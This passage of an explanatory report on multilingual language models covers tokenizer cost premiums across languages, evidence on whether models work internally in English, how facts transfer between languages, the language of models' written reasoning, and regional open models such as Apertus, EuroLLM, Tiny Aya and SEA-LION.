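| Bengali | 6.11 | 5.32 | 2.09 | 1.69 |
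| Tamil | 9.55 | 7.52 | 3.63 | 2.31 |
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.42 |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 4.24 | 4.49 | 3.14 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 3.83 | 7.69 | 6.76 |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the premium fell by about three quarters in Tamil but by only a third in Yoruba and Amharic. Tamil, which once cost almost as much as Amharic, now costs less than Yoruba. Câmara's conclusion that the languages furthest from English in the older tokenizers remain furthest away is therefore true of Amharic but not of Tamil.

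Câmara's figure of 3.6 for Vietnamese with GPT-4o's tokenizer is probably too high for ordinary text. Unicode, the standard list of characters, lets software store an accented letter either as one character or as a letter plus separate accent marks. Qwen2.5's tokenizer combines separate accents with their letters before splitting the text into tokens, and its Vietnamese premium was 1.5. Câmara's copy of the declaration may therefore store the accents separately, which would inflate the token count in most other tokenizers.

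Roy and colleagues got similar results from their programming explanations. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the premium was 1.56 for Bengali and 2.37 for Yoruba. The Yoruba figure is less certain because it comes from machine translations that the team checked only for obvious faults. The team also left error names such as "TypeError" untranslated in every language, which lowers the premiums. In items where at least three quarters of the letters were in Bengali script, the Bengali premium averaged 1.8 to 2.1, depending on the type of item.

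The Bengali premium was about 4.5 with the tokenizers of two open-weight models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B. Roy and colleagues take this as a sign that commercial companies have invested more in multilingual vocabularies than the makers of current open-weight models. But Mistral 7B dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, so neither was current when the study appeared in August 2026. Câmara measured a Bengali premium of 2.1 for DeepSeek-V3, which is also open-weight. A school that wants to run a model on its own computers can therefore avoid much of the premium by choosing one with a suitable tokenizer.

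Even well-resourced European languages still cost more than English on the newest models. In the autumn of 2026, Silfverström, a co-founder of the AI company Klang, sent the same 3,000 sentences to 12 models from nine companies and counted the tokens billed. Swedish cost between 32% and 68% more than English, and Finnish up to twice as much. This fits the results from the dialogue games in 30 languages, which cost a median of 31% more outside English.

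No comparable count covers the newest models in Yoruba or Amharic, but CLEAR tested about 200 languages. In one model, the language that needed the most tokens took 17 times as many as the one that needed the fewest, according to IT之家. CLEAR also found that a language can need few tokens even when little text is available in it. Asturian, a small language of northern Spain, doesn't appear in Common Crawl's language counts, yet it benefits from the Latin alphabet and its similarity to larger Romance languages such as Italian.

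### Premiums without unequal data

A shortage of text in some languages does not fully explain their premiums. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on a single language, using 300 megabytes of text for each of 97 languages. They then counted how many tokens each tokenizer needed for the same Flores sentences. Even with equal amounts of training text and equally large vocabularies, some languages needed far more tokens than others.

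The best predictor of a language's token count was how much the tokenizer's training text overlapped with the test sentences, which explained 24% of the variation. This suggested that some languages had unsuitable or low-quality training text. To test this, the researchers trained new tokenizers on translated sentence pairs for seven languages with especially high token counts, including Burmese, Khmer and Maltese. The new tokenizers made little difference, so poor training text probably wasn't the main cause.

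The number of spaces in a text explained 16% of the variation between languages. Most tokenizers first split a text at every space and never merge across a split. A language that expresses the same content in many short words therefore needs at least one token per word, however large the tokenizer's vocabulary. The best predictors together explained only 30% of the variation in this experiment.

### Ways to lower the premium

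A language's token premium over English can fall because its text takes fewer tokens or because English text takes more. Only the first change saves its speakers money, but some proposed remedies rely partly on the second.

The most common remedy is a larger vocabulary. OpenAI roughly doubled its vocabulary, from 100,277 entries for GPT-4 to 200,019 for GPT-4o, and every premium in the table above fell. Premiums fell much more in the Indian languages than in Yoruba or Amharic, which suggests that OpenAI also gave Indian languages a bigger share of the tokenizer's training text.

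The single-language experiments by Arnett and colleagues support this. Larger vocabularies generally lowered token counts and made the worst cases less extreme, but the researchers conclude that size alone doesn't reduce premiums, since English token counts fall too. Choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language did reduce premiums significantly. A shared tokenizer could do the equivalent by reserving more entries for the languages that need them. Each added entry makes the model larger, because the model stores a list of numbers for it. If each list has 4,096 numbers, another 100,000 entries add about 410 million parameters, which is a lot for a small model.

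Arnett and colleagues also trained tokenizers that can merge across spaces, so that a frequent phrase such as "of the" can become one token. These tokenizers lowered the premiums and reduced the number of tokens overall.

Parity-aware byte-pair encoding changes the order of the merges. At each step, it finds the language that needs the most tokens for the same content and makes the merge that most reduces that language's token count. In the tea example, its first four merges would all be for Hindi. Both चाय and "tea" would then take three tokens, but the whole training text would take 40 tokens, compared with 19 after four ordinary merges. This increase should be far smaller in a real vocabulary, where the last of 200,000 merges produce only rare words.

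Builders can also add tokens to a finished tokenizer. Câmara cites 2026 work by Churchill and Skiena that lowered premiums in 12 low-resource languages this way. The model then needs further training to learn what the new tokens mean.

Byte-level models such as Google's ByT5 read bytes directly instead of using a learned vocabulary. This narrows the differences between languages but doesn't remove them, because the same text takes more bytes in some scripts than in others. Arnett and colleagues list byte premiums, relative to English, of 3.51 for Burmese, 3.64 for Dzongkha and 3.94 for Shan. Shan's premium is far below the 15 it had with tokens, mostly because the English text becomes longer when it is split into bytes. An English token covers about 4.5 bytes on average, so where a Shan text once took 15 tokens for each English one, it would now take nearly 18 bytes, giving the model slightly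 more units to process than before.

Two other designs try to make byte-based models treat languages more equally. MYTE replaces long strings of bytes with short codes for meaningful parts of words, which greatly reduces the premiums, but someone first has to compile a list of those parts. MAGNET uses a separate predictor for each script to decide where to divide the text, then combines the bytes in each segment into one unit. Arnett and colleagues report that MAGNET also reduces the disparity between languages.

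Câmara argues for vocabularies built from languages other than English, citing Tucano, a Brazilian model with a Portuguese vocabulary. Tucano's tokenizer had lower premiums than the six other tokenizers in 11 of 13 Latin-alphabet languages, mostly African and Indigenous American ones. In Guarani, its premium was 1.61, compared with 2.11 for GPT-4o's tokenizer.

Câmara calls Tucano's vocabulary cheaper for these languages, but the premiums don't show that, because they are relative to English, which Tucano also splits into more pieces. With Tucano, a text takes 36% fewer tokens in Portuguese than in English, while with GPT-4o's tokenizer it takes 15% more. If both tokenizers need about the same number of tokens for Portuguese, Tucano needs about 80% more than GPT-4o's for English and 37% more for Guarani. Comparing the actual token counts would show whether Tucano needs fewer tokens for these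 languages.

Sellers could also charge by the character or by the completed task instead of by the token. Prices would then be more equal across languages, but in languages that need more tokens, replies would still be slower and the context window would still hold less text.

### Does a lower premium make a model more accurate?

Needing more tokens for the same text may also make a model perform worse in a language. Developers often plan training as a number of tokens, and a language that needs three times as many tokens fits only a third as much content into that number. The model also has to piece together words from fragments that mean nothing by themselves. On the other hand, in a language with little training text, a whole-word token may occur too rarely for the model to learn much about it, while the word's fragments also occur in other words.

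Models tend to be less accurate in languages with more tokens per word. *The Token Tax* (2025) reports this for ten models answering exam questions in 16 African languages. But the languages that tokenizers split into many pieces are usually also those with the least training text, so the tokenizer may not be the cause. In the same study, models that reasoned before answering scored 8 to 12 points higher in African languages than those that didn't. On general facts about the world, the hardest subject, the reasoning models scored 12 to 14 points lower in African languages than in English, compared with about 25 points lower for the other models, so much of the gap can evidently be closed without changing the tokenizer.

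Controlled experiments give mixed results on whether tokenizers that split text into fewer tokens improve performance. Arnett and colleagues cite earlier studies in which they did. They also cite a 2024 English-only experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, which varied several features of the tokenizer and found no relationship between token count and performance. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) compared 24 tokenizers from major model families and likewise found that no measure of tokenizer quality predicted English scores once model size was taken into account.

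These results are for English, where the tokenizer is least likely to hurt performance, so they can't rule out an effect in Tamil or Amharic. The strongest sign of an effect in a multilingual model is the vocabulary experiment by Conneau and colleagues, in which accuracy rose with a larger vocabulary although the whole model was no bigger. But besides changing the number of tokens, a larger vocabulary gives the model more separate entries for storing information about words.

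Tokens per word can also be a misleading measure of tokenizer quality. Chiu reports that GPT-2's tokenizer produced 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English. Newer tokenizers bring the ratio below 4. Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that counts words by looking for spaces can count a whole sentence as one word. For this reason, Arnett and colleagues instead compare the total number of tokens in sentences with the same meaning.

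Models can perform well in a language despite a high premium. Yoruba had a high premium with all six general-purpose tokenizers Câmara measured, yet the strongest commercial models now answer exam questions almost as well in Yoruba as in English. Unless these models' tokenizers encode Yoruba much more efficiently than those six, a lower premium would mainly make the models cheaper and faster for Yoruba speakers.

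## Do models work in English internally, and does knowledge carry across languages?

When a model trained mostly on English translates a French word into Chinese, its middle layers often point to the English word first. The model is probably using concepts that all its languages share and that lie closest to English, rather than translating into English and back. In models trained largely on Japanese, Japanese can take the place of English. Facts carry over only partly. In a 2025 test, the best models could repeat about two thirds of their correct answers when the question was asked in another language. Most models write out their reasoning in English, and making them reason in the user's language tends to make them somewhat less accurate.

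### Reading a model's middle layers

A language model is a stack of layers. It represents each token of the text as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds a correction to that vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to score each entry in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because the vector has the same length in every layer, researchers can apply this last step to a vector from the middle of the stack. This technique, called the logit lens, shows roughly which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

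Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a family of Meta models whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, they showed the model four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as *fleur* ("flower"), to translate. They chose Chinese words that, like their English equivalents, are a single token, so that they could compare the probabilities of 花 and "flower" in each layer.

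The largest Llama 2 has 80 layers. In the first 40, the lens gave nearly equal probabilities to all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. In layers 41 to 70, the English word was the most likely, although the task involved no English. The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The pattern was the same for German and Russian words, and in a task where the model filled in a missing word.

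The tokenizer may explain part of this detour through English. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English. With French, German and Russian words, English rose first even in this task. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French ones and 13% of the Russian ones. If a Russian word has no token of its own, the lens can't show it directly.

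### Translation or shared concepts?

Llama 2 might translate the question into English, find the English answer and translate that into Chinese. Or its middle layers might represent the concept of a flower in a form that it uses for every language. Since most of its training text was English, that representation would be closest to the word "flower". The lens shows the nearest token, so it would show "flower" in both cases.

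Wendler and colleagues prefer the second explanation, because most of a middle-layer vector has no effect on the next token. They measured how closely the vectors line up with the directions that represent tokens, on a scale where a typical token scores 100%. The vectors scored about 20% until layer 70 and rose to 30% at the end, as the Chinese word became the model's prediction. If the model had been predicting an English word at layer 50, a similar rise should have appeared there.

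Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, tested how changing a model's middle layers affects its output. To steer a model towards love, for example, a researcher subtracts its vector for "hate" from its vector for "love" and adds the difference, called a steering vector, while the model writes. They tried this with 72 words in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin on four open-weight models. An attempt succeeded if the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the word. Steering vectors computed from English generally worked best, even better than those from the language the model was writing in.

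This shows that the English-like part of the middle layers influences what a model writes. It also counts against a fully neutral concept space, where vectors from every language should work about equally well. But it doesn't show whether models translate through English or use concepts that lie near English, because English vectors would work best either way. English vectors may also be more precise, since these models have learned English best.

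Two other results from Schut and colleagues better fit the idea that models use concepts shared across languages. When the models wrote freely, the English equivalents of nouns and verbs often appeared in the middle layers, but in two of the models the equivalents of grammatical words rarely did. A model that translated whole sentences would need both kinds of word. The researchers also posed the same question about a capital city in two languages and blended the model's vectors for the two versions. Accuracy stayed between the model's accuracy in each language, and the change was mainly in the language of the answer. This suggests that the model stores the fact and the language at least partly separately.

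### Models trained on Japanese

If the training text determines which language appears in the middle layers, a model trained on a lot of Japanese should show Japanese there. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three models with 13 billion parameters each.

| Model | Training text | Middle layers when writing Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 90% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
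| Swallow | Llama 2 plus 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese | Mostly Japanese |

LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese over English when it wrote Chinese, which shares many characters with Japanese, but favoured English when it wrote French. This suggests that English has no special role in how language models work, and that it appears in the middle layers of most models because it dominates their training text.

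A model can also draw on facts associated with its dominant language. Zhong and colleagues asked the models in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. The answer is April, but Llama 2's middle layers favoured September, when American schools start, and the right answer appeared only in later layers. The wrong month appeared in just one layer of Swallow and in no layer of LLM-jp. This is one example, but language-neutral concepts alone wouldn't explain it.

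### Different probes give different answers

How much English researchers find depends on their method. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same vectors. The first two were the logit lens and the tuned lens, which first learns to convert each layer's vectors into the form the last layer produces. The third ignored the vocabulary and checked which language's typical vectors a given vector most resembled.

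In later layers, the logit lens showed much more English than the tuned lens and the comparison of vectors, which leaned towards the language of the task. The contrast was greatest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, the most multilingual model, both the logit lens and the comparison of vectors showed little English. The tuned lens can't rule out a detour through English, because it learns to predict the final output and may therefore hide one. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that none of these methods directly reveals a single internal language.

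It's also unclear whether the internal language affects accuracy. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tests the idea that models do best when they keep to one language across their layers. The researchers tried to disrupt this consistency by padding the prompts with English, Japanese or Chinese text. On questions about countries and cultures, the correlation between inconsistency and accuracy ranged from −0.97 to +0.98 across models and settings. Each correlation is based on only five data points, and in some settings the models got almost every question wrong. The experiment gives no good reason to think consistency helps.

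### Facts documented in one language

Shared concepts would be especially useful if they let a model learn a fact from German text and state it in Hindi. In *ECLEKTIC*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) designed a test of this ability. They looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. Google's Gemini wrote a question from the opening sentences of each article. People checked the questions and removed any that tested general knowledge or couldn't be translated. The researchers then asked models the remaining 384 questions in all 12 languages, without showing them the articles.

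Overall success is the share of cases where a model answers correctly in both the article's language and the test language. The transfer score covers only the questions the model gets right in the article's language, and is the share of those that it also gets right in the test language.

| Model | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
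| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 2.8% | 23.5% |

Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best overall result and carried over 65% of the facts it knew. GPT-4o's transfer score was slightly higher, but the difference is within the margin of error. The averages appear to include each question in its original language, where transfer is 100% by definition. Without those cases, Gemini's 65% would be about 62%.

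Facts transferred more easily between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over 23.5% of facts from Portuguese to Japanese but 100% from German to Indonesian, two unrelated languages that both use the Latin alphabet. The German-to-Indonesian result is based on at most 16 questions, but transfer was also high between other pairs of Latin-alphabet languages.

The main difficulty was recalling the facts. When Gemini 2.0 Flash had the original article in its prompt, its overall success rose from 34.5% to 94.3%, so it could usually read in one language and answer in another. A hint to use its knowledge from other languages hardly helped. Naming the right language raised its success to 41.4%, and adding the article's title raised it to 47.4%. The gain from naming the language suggests that the model had stored some facts it couldn't recall without help. The gain from adding the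 title is weaker evidence of this, because a title can give away part of an answer.

### Newer models and a different score

*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer scores of 78% for Gemini 3 Flash, 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus is generally more capable than Sonnet but scored lower here, so transfer doesn't simply follow overall ability. Newer models have since replaced all three, and their scores don't seem to have been published yet.

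Bajpai and colleagues argue that the transfer score is misleading because it also reflects how reliably a model recalls facts in the original language. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time in German and half the time in Hindi. Only half of its correct answers in German will be matched by a correct answer in Hindi, so its transfer score is 50%, even though it does equally well in both languages.

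They instead ask each question ten times per language and fit a line through the success rates:

*T* = *m* × *S*

*S* is the success rate in the original language and *T* is the average rate in the others. The slope *m* is the score, and a slope of 1 means that nothing is lost. The transfer score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS was 53.5% with 20 billion parameters and 61% with 120 billion, but the slope was about 0.82 for both. The larger model recalled facts more reliably but didn't carry a larger share of them over to other languages. By the slope measure, each model's success rate falls by about a fifth in another language, much less than it would appear from the transfer scores.

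The same study found that models have clearly improved over time. On school mathematics and multiple-choice exam questions, the best models do almost as well in other languages as in English. The models did worse on the ECLeKTic questions, which depend on recalling rare facts.

The amount of text in the second language may have little effect on transfer. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025), GPT-5 scored 45.8% on ECLeKTic when facts had to move between high-resource languages and 45.3% when they had to move from a high-resource language to a low-resource one. These scores probably use a stricter measure than the 2025 transfer scores, so GPT-5 isn't necessarily worse than GPT-4o.

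### Removing facts from Persian text

ECLeKTic relies on the assumption that if a language's Wikipedia has no article on a subject, the model has seen little about it in that language. Only the model's developers could check this. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, avoided the problem by controlling the training text. They continued pretraining an English model with 572 million parameters on about 55 billion tokens of Persian, after removing every Persian sentence that named any of 437 chosen subjects, such as Albert Einstein.

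They then tested the model on 500 facts about those subjects, such as where Einstein died. For each fact, they put five plausible answers into Persian sentences and counted the one the model gave the highest probability as its choice. Random guessing would score 20%. The original English model, with no Persian training, scored 26.0%, which the researchers used as the baseline.

The table shows the accuracy in Persian, separately for facts that the same model got right and wrong in English.

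| Persian training text | Right in English | Wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Full text | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| No sentences naming the subjects | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Similar amount of other text removed | 61.6% | 30.1% |

With the subjects removed, the model scored 39.9% on the facts it had got right in English and near chance on those it had got wrong. Most of this 15.5-point difference probably comes from knowledge learned in English. After correction for guessing, about a fifth of the English facts carried over. The real share may be slightly higher, because some of the correct English answers were lucky guesses. Removing other text did not lower the score, so the drop from 59.7% to 39.9% came from the missing facts, not from less training.

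Facts about subjects that were common in the English text carried over best. Transfer was near the minimum for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and reached about 50% for the most common ones. Subjects from the Persian-speaking world had a median of 284 English mentions and a transfer score of 25.0%. Even for subjects with one to ten million English mentions, the model scored 51%, compared with 82% when it had also been trained on Persian text about them.

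Oji and colleagues also replaced the removed sentences with neutral ones that kept each subject's name in the Persian text. This lowered the transfer score to 35.6%, so unfamiliar names alone don't explain the poor result. The experiment covers one pair of languages with different scripts, and the model is about 300 times smaller than BLOOM.

### Invented people

Researchers can also ensure that a model learns a fact in only one language by inventing the fact. *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* (Lasik, Dušek and Lango, 2026) does this with a benchmark called CLKT_X, which contains about 400 invented people with Polish names, each with a date of birth, a date of death and a home city. The researchers fine-tuned models on questions and answers about all of these people in one language and about half of them in a second language. They then tested the models in the second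 language on the other half.

CLKT_X covers six language pairs, five of them from English and one from Polish to Czech. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had the best result, 46.75% from English to French. It scored 46% in Italian, 28% in Polish, 27% in Chinese and 15% in Japanese. The 1-billion-parameter version did better than the larger model in Japanese, at 23%. Further pretraining on Polish raised the larger model's Polish score to 42%.

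For real people, by contrast, when the 8-billion-parameter model answered a question correctly in English, it was also correct in the other languages about 90% to 94% of the time. Consistent answers are poor evidence that knowledge carries across languages, because a model's training data may include information about a real person in each language.

These results may not apply to much larger models, since Lasik and colleagues tested none above 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on a few kinds of question also differs from pretraining, where facts appear in many contexts. Among European languages, CLKT_X can't separate the effect of script from the effect of similarity to English, but its low scores in Chinese and Japanese agree with ECLeKTic's.

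### When the facts are in the prompt

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, so they don't have to recall every fact. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when those documents are in two languages. Eight models were given an English Wikipedia article and its counterpart in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. Only the non-English article contained the fact being asked about. All the facts were more recent than the models' training data, so the models had to rely on the documents.

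The five commercial models, including GPT-5.5, found the fact about equally often whether the question was in English or in the other language. The three open-weight models, each with about 8 billion parameters, scored 12 to 18 points lower when the question was in English. These results agree with ECLeKTic's finding that a model can use a foreign-language article much better than it can recall one.

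The researchers then put a conflicting version of the fact into the English article. All the models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, they answered with the original version 55.7 points more often when the question was in that version's language. The preference reversed when the researchers swapped the two versions. A Korean speaker and an English speaker can therefore get different answers from a model given the same two documents, even if it reads both well.

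### The language of written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they usually write it in English. Skorobogat and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B reasoned in English 91% to 99% of the time on INCLUDE, the collection of local exam questions, but answered in the language of the question. A large Qwen 3 model reasoned entirely in the question's language on the same test.

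A model may also treat two foreign languages differently. *HealMed* examined 15 answers per language from HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model. Nine of the Japanese answers included visible reasoning, which was mostly in Japanese in seven cases. Seven of the Thai answers included visible reasoning, and it was mostly in English in all seven. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a correct answer in Thai doesn't mean the model can reason in Thai.

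When a model reasons in the user's language, the user can check the reasoning, but the model tends to be less accurate. *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, forced a small Qwen 3 model to reason in the user's language by writing the first words of its reasoning for it. The model's score fell by an average of 2.17 points. After further training, it scored higher than the original model while reasoning in the user's language.

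*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) describes a similar method for mathematics. The researchers started the reasoning with a word such as *d'accord* in French or *sawa* in Swahili. The model then kept to the user's language much more often, with a small loss of accuracy. They also trained a version of the model to reason in the language of the question. It did so more consistently in most languages, but its accuracy fell, especially in low-resource languages.

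Tests may underestimate how much worse models reason in languages other than English, because models often switch back to English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports this switching in models made to reason in Japanese. If a model starts in Japanese but does the hard part in English, its score doesn't measure how well it reasons in Japanese. *ExpLang* (2026) therefore also gives scores that count an answer as wrong if its reasoning is in the wrong language.

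English isn't necessarily the best reasoning language for every problem. In *ExpLang*, a model that could choose its reasoning language during training improved more in average accuracy than models trained to reason only in English.

### Reasoning before it is written

A model can also work out part of an answer internally before it writes anything. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for this hidden reasoning in 11 languages. They gave models school mathematics problems, cut off the written reasoning at various points and asked for the answer immediately. A model that answers correctly before the answer appears in its text has probably calculated some of it internally.

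The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, was right 75% of the time in English, 70% in Chinese and 38% in Swahili, averaged over all the cut-off points. The researchers also calculated a score from 0 to 1 that gives less weight to correct answers the model had already written down. The score was 0.53 in English and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. On competition mathematics it was only 0.06 in English and lower in the other languages, so the models needed to write out their reasoning for hard problems in every language.

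Some of the early answers came from memory. When the researchers changed one number in a problem that a model had solved without written reasoning, the model still gave the old answer about 30% of the time. The change didn't affect the correct answer in roughly a tenth of cases, so the true rate of memorisation is somewhat lower.

The process inside the model looked similar in every language. The correct number rose through the logit lens's ranking at about the same layers in Swahili as in English, even though accuracy was much lower in Swahili. The answers were numerals, so this use of the lens didn't require deciding which language a word belongs to. Liu and colleagues also found that the vectors for high-resource languages were closest to the English ones, and they suggest that hidden reasoning follows a path centred on English. These results fit a shared process that works less well when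 the model understands the question poorly, though similar vectors don't prove that the model uses English.

### Asking through English

Users can explicitly tell a model to translate their question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested this with 50 questions in Kazakh and Mongolian on facts, reasoning, technical topics and local culture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped grade the answers. The table shows the average scores for two groups of models.

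| Models | English | Kazakh, direct | Kazakh, through English | Mongolian, direct | Mongolian, through English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick | 92.2% | 88.2% | 87.1% | 87.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2% | 79.2% | 81.3% | 75.3% | 79.7% |

Translating through English raised the scores of the two Chinese models by about 2 points in Kazakh and 4 in Mongolian, but slightly lowered those of the other five. Beibitkhan suggests that those five already reason through English internally, so translating explicitly adds nothing. They also had less to gain, since their scores without translation were already within 5 points of their English scores.

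These differences are too small to be reliable. The Chinese models together gave only 100 answers in each condition, so the gain in Mongolian equals about four more perfect answers. The study includes no margins of error. The detour also made the answers much shorter, which could affect the grades for completeness.

An eighth model, Aya Expanse, scored 20% or less in both Kazakh and Mongolian with either method, and often wrote Kyrgyz instead of Kazakh. Without it, the study's average gaps fall from 13.8 to about 6 points in Kazakh and from 16.7 to about 8 in Mongolian.

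## What have builders done since BLOOM, and what has it achieved?

Since BLOOM, builders have trained open models on far more text and in many more languages. Most regional projects now adapt an existing model, at a small fraction of BLOOM's cost. The results are mixed. A Swiss model with 8 billion parameters translates into Romansh much better than a Google model almost four times its size, but the Google model does better on questions about Switzerland. Regional models do best in languages that general models have barely learned. The number of languages claimed for a model is a poor guide to what it can do, because many such counts include every language that appears anywhere in the training text.

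### The main routes

Some public projects still train a model from scratch, as BigScience did. Other builders add languages to an already trained model, or build a general-purpose model with broad language coverage as one of its aims. The language counts below come from the builders themselves.

| Model | Released | Method | Parameters (billions) | Languages | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
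| Apertus 1.5 | July 2026 | From scratch | 8 and 70 | 1,811 | 15 trillion tokens, then 4 or 2 trillion more |
| EuroLLM-22B | February 2026 | From scratch | 22 | 35 | 4 trillion tokens |
| Tiny Aya | March 2026 | Small multilingual model with regional versions | 3.35 | 70 | Web text, then millions of instructions |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2026 | General-purpose | Up to 397 | 201 | 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 |
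| Gemma 4 | 2026 | General-purpose | Up to 31 | Over 140 | 14 trillion tokens for Gemma 3 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 | September 2026 | Adapted from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 | 30 and 120 | At least 11 regional | 150 or 33.5 billion tokens more |
| Latam-GPT | 2026 | Adapted from Meta's Llama 3.1 | 70 | 3 | 300 billion tokens more |

### Public models trained from scratch

Apertus is the closest successor to BLOOM. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and published the data and code as well as the parameters. About 40% of the pretraining text is not in English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). That is roughly 6 trillion tokens, 16 times as many as BLOOM was trained on in all its languages. The team used only openly available text and removed pages whose owners have opted out of AI crawling, including copies archived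 before they opted out.

Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July (CSCS, 2026). The team continued training both sizes of the model on text, images and audio. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the smaller model's score rose from 55.5% to 59.4% on Global MMLU and from 47.0% to 66.2% on school mathematics in several languages.

A Qwen 3.5 model of similar size scored 74.6% on Global MMLU. Xu and colleagues write that Qwen leads by 13 points on English knowledge tests but by only two or three on multilingual and cultural tests. In their own results, the lead is that small on only a few of those tests. Qwen's lead is 15 points on Global MMLU and 14 on INCLUDE, and it averages about 6 across the 12 tests they list.

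A group of European universities and companies built EuroLLM for the 24 official languages of the European Union and 11 others, including Arabic, Hindi and Ukrainian. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares the largest EuroLLM model with other open models, using scores averaged over the EU languages.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Translated MMLU | MMLU-ProX (harder) | Translation (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
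| EuroLLM | 22 | 65.6 | 46.8 | 88.9 |
| Apertus 1.0 | 70 | 61.7 | 37.8 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 75.8 | 61.6 | 88.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 32 | 79.9 | 71.3 | 86.0 |

EuroLLM translates about as well as Gemma 3 but scores 10 points lower on the exam questions. Its builders had 4 trillion tokens to train on, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen's. Learning to translate probably takes much less text than learning the facts in an exam.

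### From Aya 101 to Tiny Aya

The Canadian company Cohere has twice changed how many languages it aims to cover. Its Aya project began with a model for 101 languages, described in *Aya Model* (2024). Cohere's researchers made it by fine-tuning Google's mT5 on instructions, and more than 3,000 people from 110 countries contributed.

The next model, Aya 23, covered only 23 languages. The team had found that adding so many languages hurt performance, according to *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026). But Aya 23 was also based on a different model, Cohere's own Command, so comparing it with the previous model doesn't show how much the extra languages lowered performance.

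Tiny Aya covers 70 languages with only 3.35 billion parameters. It is small enough to run on a phone, according to Cohere's *Tiny Aya* documentation. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) present it in *Tiny Aya* as an alternative to ever-larger models, with balanced performance across languages. One version serves all 70 languages, and three more specialise in groups of regions, such as Africa and West Asia.

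In the grammar test by Chen and Jumelet, by contrast, Tiny Aya's performance was strongly skewed towards the languages with the most text, and it did poorly in those with a medium or small amount. The test is somewhat unfair to Tiny Aya, because at least 31 of the 101 languages tested are outside the 70 that Cohere claims it supports.

### Qwen and Gemma

Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are general-purpose families of open-weight models. Neither company publishes its training text, so outsiders can't check how much of it is in each language. Both families score well above the public projects' models. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters scored 84.7% on Global MMLU and Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion scored 83.0%, while the larger Apertus 1.5 scored 66.5%.

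A bigger model from the same family can score higher without performing more equally across languages. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen 3.5 as agents in 11 languages, on tasks such as searching for information and adapting to changes. The average success rate was 10.5% for the 35-billion-parameter model and 20.0% for the 397-billion-parameter model, but the gap between languages did not close.

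### Models adapted for one region

AI Singapore, a national research programme, builds the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asia. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the latest version, which began as two finished models from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series. The team adapted them in three steps:

1. It continued pretraining on regional instructions, sentences paired with English translations, and material on reasoning and code.
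2. It fine-tuned the models on examples and on their own answers. For each token the model wrote, a much larger Nvidia model supplied the probabilities it would have given to the alternatives, and training moved the smaller model towards them.
3. It merged each result with one of Nvidia's own finished models.

The team then tested the models on SEA-HELM, a set of tests it develops with native speakers. Scores are adjusted for guessing, so 0 means no better than chance.

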